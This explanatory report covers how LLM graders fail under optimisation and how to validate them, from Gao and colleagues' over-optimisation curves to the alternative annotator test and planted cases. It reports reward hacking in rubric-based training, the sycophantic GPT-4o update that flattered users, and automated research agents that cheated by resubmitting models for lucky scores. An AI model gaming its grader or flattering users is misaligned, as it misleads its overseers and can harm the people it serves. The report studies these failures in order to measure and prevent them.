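Training worked better for Gemma. Liao and colleagues rewarded it when its verdict on the whole set of rules matched the one implied by its original rule-by-rule verdicts, and inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5% on new conversations. The trained model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules. The same method made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, more consistent mainly by teaching it to report a violation almost every time. The reward also treats the rule-by-rule verdicts as the right ones, though Liao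 and colleagues say that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid.

Clearer rules made Gemma a more consistent judge without any change to the model. In a procedure called RuleForge, one model revises the rules while another searches for cases where they are still ambiguous. The two best revisions made Gemma consistent on 18% and 21% of the conversations where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on 4% of those where it had been consistent. Both revisions added explicit priorities and exemptions.

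*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a method that converts a rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusts the distribution of scores. The results stayed fairly stable when researchers reworded the rubric or reordered its criteria.

Stable verdicts can still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but no more with people. A developer who revises a rubric until the judges agree still needs people to check whether the new verdicts match what the policy's authors meant.

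## What happens when models are optimised against the grader?

Developers use graders to decide which outputs, training texts and models to keep, as well as to report results. They are then more likely to keep whatever the grader overrates, so the grader's mistakes build up in the finished system. If developers optimise hard enough against the grader, the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. This is over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

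Developers put pressure on a score in four main ways:

- **Selecting outputs.** The model writes n responses to a request, and the developer keeps the one with the best score. This is best-of-n sampling.
- **Training on the score.** In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.
- **Filtering training data.** The developer deletes texts that the grader flags before any model learns from them.
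- **Choosing among versions.** The developer builds several models and releases the one that scores best.

Best-of-n can only pick from what the model already writes. Reinforcement learning is more powerful because it can make a trick that the model produced once by chance much more frequent. Choosing among versions by score favours lucky ones, even though no model trains on the grader. If a team tests 20 equally safe versions and each score has a standard error of 1 point, the highest-scoring version will look about 1.9 points better than it is, on average.

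### A hundred chances to be wrong

Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, independently. Over 100 harmless outputs, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, so attacks that make thousands of attempts get inflated success rates. A developer who selects outputs that the grader rates as safe has the opposite problem. If every response a model gives to some request is harmful, and the grader independently misses 5% of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 responses passes. Best-of-n will then select a harmful response.

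Errors are often correlated, which can make the result very different. Suppose the average is 2% because the grader flags every harmless output for 2% of requests, perhaps because of one word in the request, and none for the other 98%. A hundred tries then produce a false flag for only 2% of requests, the same as a single try. If the grader instead flags a fifth of the harmless outputs for 10% of requests, and none for the rest, a hundred tries produce at least one false flag for about 10% of requests. For a given average error rate, this kind of correlation lowers the chance of at least one false flag. But it also makes the remaining false flags more convincing, because the grader will flag further outputs for the same request too.

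Correlated errors are worse when a model trains on the score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

A model optimised against a grader can learn to produce whatever the grader is biased towards, such as longer answers, which is usually called "reward hacking". It can't learn to exploit random errors in the scores. The harm comes from errors that depend on something the model can change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a grader that adds the same constant to every score still ranks outputs correctly, so selecting by its scores does no harm.

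### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly the damage builds up. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's responses had really improved.

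They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original:

KL = average of ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] over the optimised model's responses y,

where π(y) is the probability that the optimised model gives to a response and π₀(y) is the probability that the original gave it. KL is zero if nothing has changed. If the optimised model writes only the kind of response that the original wrote 1% of the time, in the same proportions as before, KL is ln 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 100 responses gives a KL of 3.6.

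Two simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted the gold scores. Each curve starts at zero for the original model, and the constants a and b are fitted separately for each method.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b d) | d(a − b ln d) |
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | a/b | e^(a/b) |

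The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is a − 2bd for best-of-n and a − b − b ln d for reinforcement learning. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. The gain disappears at d = 4, but that would take about 24 million responses, so few people would get there by sampling. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score peaks at d = 2.7 and the gain is gone by d = 7.4, and a long training run can continue past both points.

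The best-of-n formula is better supported than the one for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose it using data on up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score that optimisation could reach, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

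Random noise alone would not make the gold score fall. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, the share of an apparent gain that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the gold score and the proxy's error have equal variances, half the gain in the proxy score is real, and the gold score keeps rising at half the proxy score's rate. Gao and colleagues attribute the gold score's actual decline mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers, and keep rewarding length when answers are already far too long.

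The "gold" standard was itself a model, so the experiment shows how a small reward model differs from a larger one, but not how either differs from human judgment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out a second source of error, since human annotators may prefer an answer that only looks right.

### What newer experiments have changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of label data. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

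σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among responses, K is the permitted KL, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more optimisation can't help and may hurt. The limit on KL should therefore rise with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL. Extra labels bring slow returns. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

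Experiments with a much larger, 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted this pattern well. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, but plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues left testing with human preferences to future work.

Over-optimisation also occurs with LLM judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the criteria for which the judge had newly given the model credit were ones where a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected that credit.

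| Training judge | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the model was by the end mostly learning how to get credit it had not earned. A stronger judge helped a great deal, but up to about a quarter of the new credits were still wrong by the panel's standard. Typical mistakes were giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, and giving credit for a claim the answer only implied.

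The previous study again used a set of models as its reference, whereas *Better Call Reward* (2026) used legal questions whose answers researchers could check. Reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 changed the other way. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. In a smaller test, accuracy dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, so it may have improved little or not at all at first. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found is therefore not the only possible pattern.

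Direct evidence from human ratings covers only very weak optimisation. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) used several people's ratings of the same texts to predict how quality would change if texts that a proxy scores highly received more weight. The paper's formula, A√KL + B·KL, has the same shape as the best-of-n curve, and it predicted human ratings of new texts better than the proxy's average agreement with people did. But the formula was tested only up to a KL of 0.10, which is less than the 0.19 produced by picking the better of two responses.

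### Detoxified models and the scores that remain

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) made an earlier comparison with human judgement in their toxicity study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained language models on web text after removing documents that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. The researchers also tried rejecting toxic outputs as the model produced them and steering its choice of words.

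Strict filtering combined with output rejection almost eliminated toxicity as Perspective measured it. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 fell from 44% to 1% for non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 8% for toxic prompts.

People who rated samples from each model agreed that toxicity had fallen, and their average rating fell roughly in step with the average Perspective score. But among continuations that still scored above 0.75, they found far fewer toxic than the Perspective scores would predict, and after strong detoxification most were false alarms. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

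An invented example shows why this happens. A model produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them toxic. The grader catches 400 of those and wrongly flags 100 harmless ones. Detoxification then removes 95% of the toxic outputs the grader caught, half of the false alarms, and none of the toxic outputs it missed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 400 | 20 |
| Toxic and missed | 100 | 100 |
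| Harmless and flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Reported toxicity | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| True toxicity | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Precision of the flags | 80% | 29% |

Before detoxification, the two kinds of error cancel out and the reported rate is exactly right. Afterwards, the reported rate is too low and most of the flags are wrong, although the grader has not changed. A developer who then tried to reduce the reported rate from 0.7% to zero would mostly be removing harmless text. For the same reason, Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the scores further would help. The filtering also had drawbacks, including worse coverage of minority dialects. The most strictly filtered model predicted ordinary web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

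### One tool at both ends

Welbl and colleagues filtered the training data with Perspective because it best matched the final test. They saw the danger of optimising against the grader, so they used a different classifier to reject outputs, but that classifier was trained on comments labelled by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers commonly used Perspective in both training and evaluation. Some used its scores to label new toxicity datasets and to train language models to be less toxic. Others used it to filter language models' training text. Researchers then graded the results with Perspective or with a benchmark it had labelled.

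When the same grader filters the training data and scores the resulting model, the score can hide the grader's errors. Suppose the grader flags 800 of the 1,000 insulting passages in a collection of text, and wrongly flags 200 harmless passages about gay people. Filtering removes everything it flagged. The new model learns from the 200 remaining insults and has little chance to learn how people ordinarily write about being gay. Its score is excellent partly because the grader misses the same kinds of insults in its output and doesn't measure the effect of the missing text.

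Hartmann and colleagues say their evidence for this loop is qualitative. They show that researchers used one tool at all these stages, but they don't measure how much error built up as a result. Welbl and colleagues' human ratings suggest that the loop doesn't necessarily cancel the benefits of filtering, though only an outside check could have established that.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

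Over-optimisation has also affected a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI's update to ChatGPT combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their feedback probably increased the sycophancy.

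A small change in weights can be enough. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI published no weights.)

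OpenAI then also made a mistake in choosing which version to release. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

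The thumbs ratings came from users themselves, so this failure didn't depend on a model mispredicting human labels. People can sincerely approve of an answer that is bad for them, and a grader that predicted their approval perfectly would have made the same mistake. Gao and colleagues' experiment left out this source of error. The trial with users couldn't reveal it either, because it also measured what users liked.

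### Automated researchers and graders they never saw

AI systems can now do this kind of optimisation themselves, over hundreds of attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. For each failure, several agents proposed training methods, tested them and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours.

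The agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The combined score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent couldn't win by exploiting only one or two weak graders. A method that achieved 90% on two benchmarks and 0% on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

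The gains did hold on a separate benchmark hidden from the agents, where the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer an independent test. The final test used Petri, an auditing tool in which language models probe the target over several turns and score its behaviour. The chosen methods improved on the original models for almost every failure and conversation length, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

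This is good evidence that optimising against graders can produce real improvement. It also shows that the variety of graders matters, because methods developed on a single benchmark did not generalise. The size of the gains on the agents' own benchmarks is less reliable, because each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a standard error of 2 points, the top scorer would look about 5 points better than it was.

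Some agents tried to exploit this noise. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent optimised the Petri score directly, so this result has no comparable check from a grader it didn't optimise against. Chen and colleagues describe all these tests as proxies for how models behave in real use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the more general worry that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Success in fixing failures that existing benchmarks can measure doesn't rule out such errors.

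### Why different graders make the same mistakes

Most remedies rely on more than one grader, so they work only to the extent that the graders make different errors. Graders trained on similar labels tend to make similar errors. Suppose 60% of annotators mistake a friendly greeting in African American English for an insult. Ten classifiers with different designs, all trained on these labels, will move towards a score of 0.6 for such greetings as they get better at predicting the labels. At a threshold of 0.5, all ten will flag the greetings. More data of the same kind will make the classifiers agree more closely but won't correct the error.

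Language models share errors even when they haven't been trained on the same safety labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same developer or had the same underlying design. More accurate models had more similar errors, so switching to better judges may give developers less independent evidence than they expect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a different type of judging model and found that both were wrong in the same places. Its data could not separate the possible causes, which include similar training, overly literal reading of the criteria and disagreement among the human raters. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly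 the same for both.

### How well the remedies work

**Ensembles.** A developer can average the scores of several graders, so that a trick must fool most of them. If k graders have equally large errors, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent graders. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten LLM judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. A hundred such judges would be worth only 4.6, and no number could exceed 4.8. In up to 28% of the comparisons between systems, ignoring the shared errors produced a significant difference that disappeared when the researchers took them into account.

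Ensembles of reward models have the same limit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, especially when their members differed from the start of pretraining and not just in the final stage. Some exploits still worked on every member. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically why this happens. As an ensemble grows, independent errors average out, but any bias the members share remains.

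If the best-of-n curve is right, stopping early guards against over-optimisation while keeping most of the gain. Going half the distance to the peak gives three quarters of the maximum gain. With the earlier values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, that means choosing among about six responses instead of 150.

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked no better than stopping training sooner, because the gold score at a given KL was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

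It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training score keeps rising. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stricter reference. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%.

Their remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single criterion is a steady target. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average reference score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. But the ordinary runs had peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%, so stopping them at the right moment would have worked better than dropping criteria, especially in science. Those peaks are slightly inflated because they are the highest of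 many measurements. Finding the right moment also took a reference judge that costs 20 times as much to run as the training judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that is easier to compute. They have the model write ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions, then measure how much more probability, on average, it gives those answers with the rubric than without it. Once this gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning what the rubric requires. In their four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

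**Refreshed labels.** Developers can collect new labels on the optimised model's outputs, retrain the grader and resume optimising. If this resets the curve each time, covering a distance d in k equal rounds adds b·d·ln k to the final gold score. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, one round gives 1.2, two give 2.6 and four give 4.0. Gao and colleagues derived this formula by assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up, and they expected it to fail for very short rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea in simulation. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and the problem never disappeared. New labels also can't correct a preference that annotators hold, such as a liking for flattery.

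The most informative check is a held-out grader, one that plays no part in training, selection or the decision to stop. Such a grader exposed the decline in the dropout experiment, and it supports the gains that Chen and colleagues report. But it may be less accurate on optimised outputs than on ordinary ones. Suppose the training grader and the held-out grader each miss 20% of harmful outputs in a validation set. After optimisation, 5% of the model's outputs are still harmful, all of a kind that the training grader misses. If the graders' errors are independent, the held-out grader catches 80% of these, and the measured harm rate is 4%. If the held-out grader misses 60% of what the training grader misses, the measured rate is 2%.

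The held-out grader may also need a different rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. A held-out grader that used only the same rubric would have shown a clear success, though no human verdicts settle which preference was right.

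A held-out grader also becomes a less reliable test each time developers use it to reject a version, because they are selecting for versions that it happens to overrate. Chen and colleagues had already used the hidden benchmark to choose their methods, so they needed Petri as a final test.

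## What must a validation of a grader contain?

A grader kept out of training makes a good final check only if its verdicts are right. Researchers check this with a validation, a study that compares the grader's verdicts with reference labels. A result such as "93% agreement with human labels" is hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on which outputs people labelled, who those people were and how the researchers combined their labels.

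### The steps of the study

The researchers first define in writing what the grader should measure and which cases that covers. Anthropic counts requests as material for safety evaluations if they seek harm or if they are innocent but carry a high risk of unintended harm, as with a question about the right dose of a drug. A grader validated only on malicious requests might pass an answer that gives a dangerously wrong dose, because nothing in the conversation looks suspicious. The researchers have to write the definition before the cases are labeled, or they can settle each disputed case in whichever way makes the grader look better.

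The researchers then sample outputs from the models, attacks and languages that the grader will score, since accuracy on one kind of text often doesn't carry over to another. The sample must include outputs that the grader passed. Suppose the grader flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and people label 250 of the flagged outputs and 250 of the 9,500 it passed. They find 200 harmful outputs in the first group and 5 in the second. Scaled up to all 10,000 outputs, that gives 400 harmful outputs flagged and 190 missed, so sensitivity is 400/590, or 68%. Without scaling up, the researchers would report 200/205, or 98%. If they labelled only flagged outputs, they could estimate precision (80%) but not sensitivity, because they wouldn't know how many harmful outputs the grader missed.

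Each output needs labels from several people, because a single label hides disagreement. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of German legal reasoning, cites a study in which 23 people graded the same 15 German law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.5 points apart on average. The validation study should also name the groups its annotators come from. According to RAND, LLM judges diverge from experts particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields, so labels from the general public are not enough there. Annotators should not see the grader's verdict, which could sway them. Nagl and colleagues collected three blind reviews of each answer in their validation set. They excluded reviews by the person who wrote the question from their agreement figures, because that person knew the intended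 solution.

After collecting the labels, the researchers compare the grader with individual annotators as well as with the majority, and report how well the annotators agree with one another. A grader that matches the reference label 60% of the time is about as good as people if they also match it 60% of the time, but poor if they match it 77% of the time, as Baig and colleagues estimated for research proposals.

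A validation should also report sensitivity and specificity for each dialect, language, type of harm and tested model. It should include tests with matched dialect pairs and reworded rubrics, because these can reveal a cause of error that ordinary labels don't. Reporting results by subgroup requires a lot of data. If 100 harmful outputs are split equally among ten types of harm and the grader catches eight of the ten in one type, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to that type runs from 44% to 97%.

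A validation applies to only one configuration of the grader, and the final test should use labels that weren't used to choose that configuration. A new version or prompt needs a new comparison. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that MagicSchool, an American company that makes AI tools for schools, saw the pass rate on its factual accuracy check fall from 97% to 11% in one day after a vendor upgraded the grader. An anchor set can reveal such a change with little effort. Fresh labels are also needed when the model being tested changes, because the new model may write in ways the grader has never judged.

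### Could the judge replace one of the annotators?

Agreement figures come without a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one: a judge is good enough if it represents a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does. Their test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, between 50 and 100 labelled items. For yes-or-no labels it works like this:

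1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the annotator left out.
2. Calculate ρ_judge, the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as that annotator, and ρ_human, the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_human − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
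4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test statistic in step 3 is

t = (ρ_human − ρ_judge − ε) / (s / √n),

where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers.

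The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose the judge does better than an annotator on 15 of 100 items, worse on 20, and ties on 65. Then ρ_judge is 0.80, ρ_human is 0.85 and s is about 0.59. With ε at 0.2, t is −2.5 and the judge wins. With ε at 0.1, t is −0.8 and it doesn't. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than every annotator it would replace. Whoever sets ε decides how much accuracy to give up for a lower cost, which may be a sensible trade.

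Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. Passing did not require high accuracy. On a task with 16 categories of word association, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time and still passed, because pairs of annotators agreed only 33% of the time. On a dataset where experts rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, the experts agreed 69% of the time. Gemini Flash matched their majority 54% of the time and failed, while GPT-4o matched it 63% of the time and passed.

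That dataset is the closest of the ten to safety grading, and its results varied widely between the aspects being rated. Every model passed the test on whether a reply was sensitive, but all of them failed on four of the ten aspects, often those that needed more emotional intelligence or context. A developer who ran the test only on the combined ratings could deploy GPT-4o to judge aspects on which it failed.

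The test also treats the annotators' shared view as correct. If most of them misread friendly African American English as abuse, a judge that makes the same mistake will do well. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge for this kind of task always predicts the majority vote, though they offer a variant that gives weight to minority opinions. They also warn that a judge is less likely to pass when annotators disagree heavily, because whether the judge or an annotator is closer to the rest becomes a matter of chance. A failure may then reflect an unclear rubric or a question without a shared answer, rather than a bad judge.

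For safety scores, the test's most serious weakness appears when harm is rare. If two of 100 outputs are harmful and the annotators agree on everything, a judge that calls every output harmless ties with each annotator on 98 items and loses on two. ρ_human then exceeds ρ_judge by only 0.02, so the judge passes easily, even with ε at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues provide a version of the test for unbalanced labels, and anyone validating a safety grader should use it.

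Nagl and colleagues applied the test to judges of law exam answers. Two judges from different companies passed the test when grading answers written by people, but the benchmark's main purpose is to rank answers written by AI systems, so this result covers only part of the judges' intended use.

### When more than one label is defensible

Both the test and ordinary agreement figures assume that the label a person picks is the one they believe is correct. That assumption fails when an annotator thinks "harmful" and "harmless" are both reasonable but has to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such tasks indeterminate and propose asking each annotator for a response set, which contains every label the annotator considers reasonable.

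In this invented example, annotators and two judges assess the same reply. The judges' percentages come from running each one many times.

| | Only "harmful" is reasonable | Both are | Only "harmless" is reasonable | Picks "harmful" if forced to choose | Accepts "harmful" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge A | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
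| Judge B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 70% |

Judge B assesses the reply exactly as the annotators do. But when both labels seem reasonable, it always picks "harmful", while three quarters of the annotators in that position pick "harmless". Forced-choice validation would therefore count judge A as a perfect match and judge B as wrong. If the developer wants to block replies that at least half of people could reasonably call harmful, however, judge B correctly blocks this one and judge A wrongly lets it through.

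Forced choices alone can't reveal the problem, because many combinations of response sets produce the same choices. The missing quantity is β, the chance that a person who picked "harmless" would also have accepted "harmful". If everyone who picks a label also finds it reasonable, then

share who accept "harmful" = share who pick it + β × share who pick "harmless".

In the example β is 0.5 for the annotators, which gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. For judge A it is zero.

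Among real judges rating the fluency of summaries, estimated β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. Guerdan and colleagues chose judges by various agreement measures, then checked how well those judges made blocking decisions and estimated how common a property was. In one fluency comparison, a forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing it added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. An early experiment on toxic comments, with five judges, found that standard validation could select a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by Guerdan and colleagues' method. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 tasks and nine language models and reports a maximum gap of 31%.

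These figures are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The human ratings were forced choices in all 11 tasks, so the researchers had to assume β values for the annotators, within the range they had measured in the judges. They also kept β the same for every item in a task, though real annotators may give the benefit of the doubt to a joke but not to medical advice.

The easiest remedy is to tell annotators what to do when they are undecided between labels, such as by adding a "maybe" option with a clear definition. Where that isn't possible, researchers can collect response sets and sum the squared differences between the shares of people and of judge runs that accept each label. For judge A in the example this is (0.7 − 0.4)² + (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.10, and for judge B it is zero. Response sets take annotators more effort, but in the experiments 100 items with both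 forced choices and response sets were enough to estimate β and choose a judge almost as well. If only forced choices exist, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the KL divergence from the annotators' distribution to the judge's, which is large when the judge hardly ever gives a label that many people chose.

The alternative annotator test also uses forced choices, so replies like this one would lower judge B's score. A developer who runs the test on a safety rubric should first decide how annotators should treat doubtful cases.

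### Rare harms and planted cases

If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 outputs will contain no harmful ones about 37% of the time. Measuring a sensitivity of around 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 harmful outputs, so a team would have to label about 62,000 random ones. Most teams can't label that many, so they instead write or collect outputs known to be harmful and check whether the grader flags them.

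MagicSchool did this for 21 LLM judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis. Analysts use the flags to decide what to fix, but false alarms had overwhelmed the analysts. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures the judges had reported over six months and did not confirm 94% of them. The team chose a better model for each judge, rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear or pervasive failures counted, and often required several runs of the same judge to agree before raising a flag. It tested the changes on 2,482 synthetic benchmark cases and 570 planted severe failures.

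| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the benchmark | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that reviewers confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Planted failures caught by the weakest judge | 73.3% | 100% |

This is a large improvement for the analysts, but it is weaker evidence about safety than it looks. Of the 43 confirmed flags, 30 concerned malformed or cut-off replies, and the student-safety judge raised only about six flags. The two audits also used different methods, since fixed rules helped dismiss flags in the first while people checked every flag in the second. Nobody labelled the benchmark cases that no judge flagged, so it is unknown how often the judges miss ordinary failures.

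A perfect score on planted cases can overstate a judge's sensitivity. If a judge catches all n cases, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 0.025^(1/n). That is 73.5% for the judges with 12 cases and 95.4% for student safety, which had 79. These limits hold only if the planted cases resemble a random sample of real severe failures, and they did not, because the team designed each case to be unmistakable and dropped the borderline ones. Some of the models that wrote candidate cases also served as judges. The team deployed the four most critical judges only if they caught every planted case, so their perfect scores partly reflect that selection.

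Planted cases of this kind can hide a loss of sensitivity to subtler harm. Suppose a single run flags a blatant failure 99% of the time and a subtle one 60% of the time. If all three runs must flag a failure for it to count, the judge catches 97% of the blatant failures but only 22% of the subtle ones. Rohlfs and colleagues record split verdicts separately at lower priority, and say that the unanimity rule would be inappropriate for front-line moderation.

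When a grader misses a planted case, the miss reveals a definite gap. Catching one is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the grader can recognise that example. Researchers can make catches more informative by basing cases on real incidents, having people outside the grader's team write them, and varying how obvious the harm is. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a $5 million grant programme, Anthropic asks for cases at several levels of severity with separate results for each, which would show the drop from 97% to 22%.

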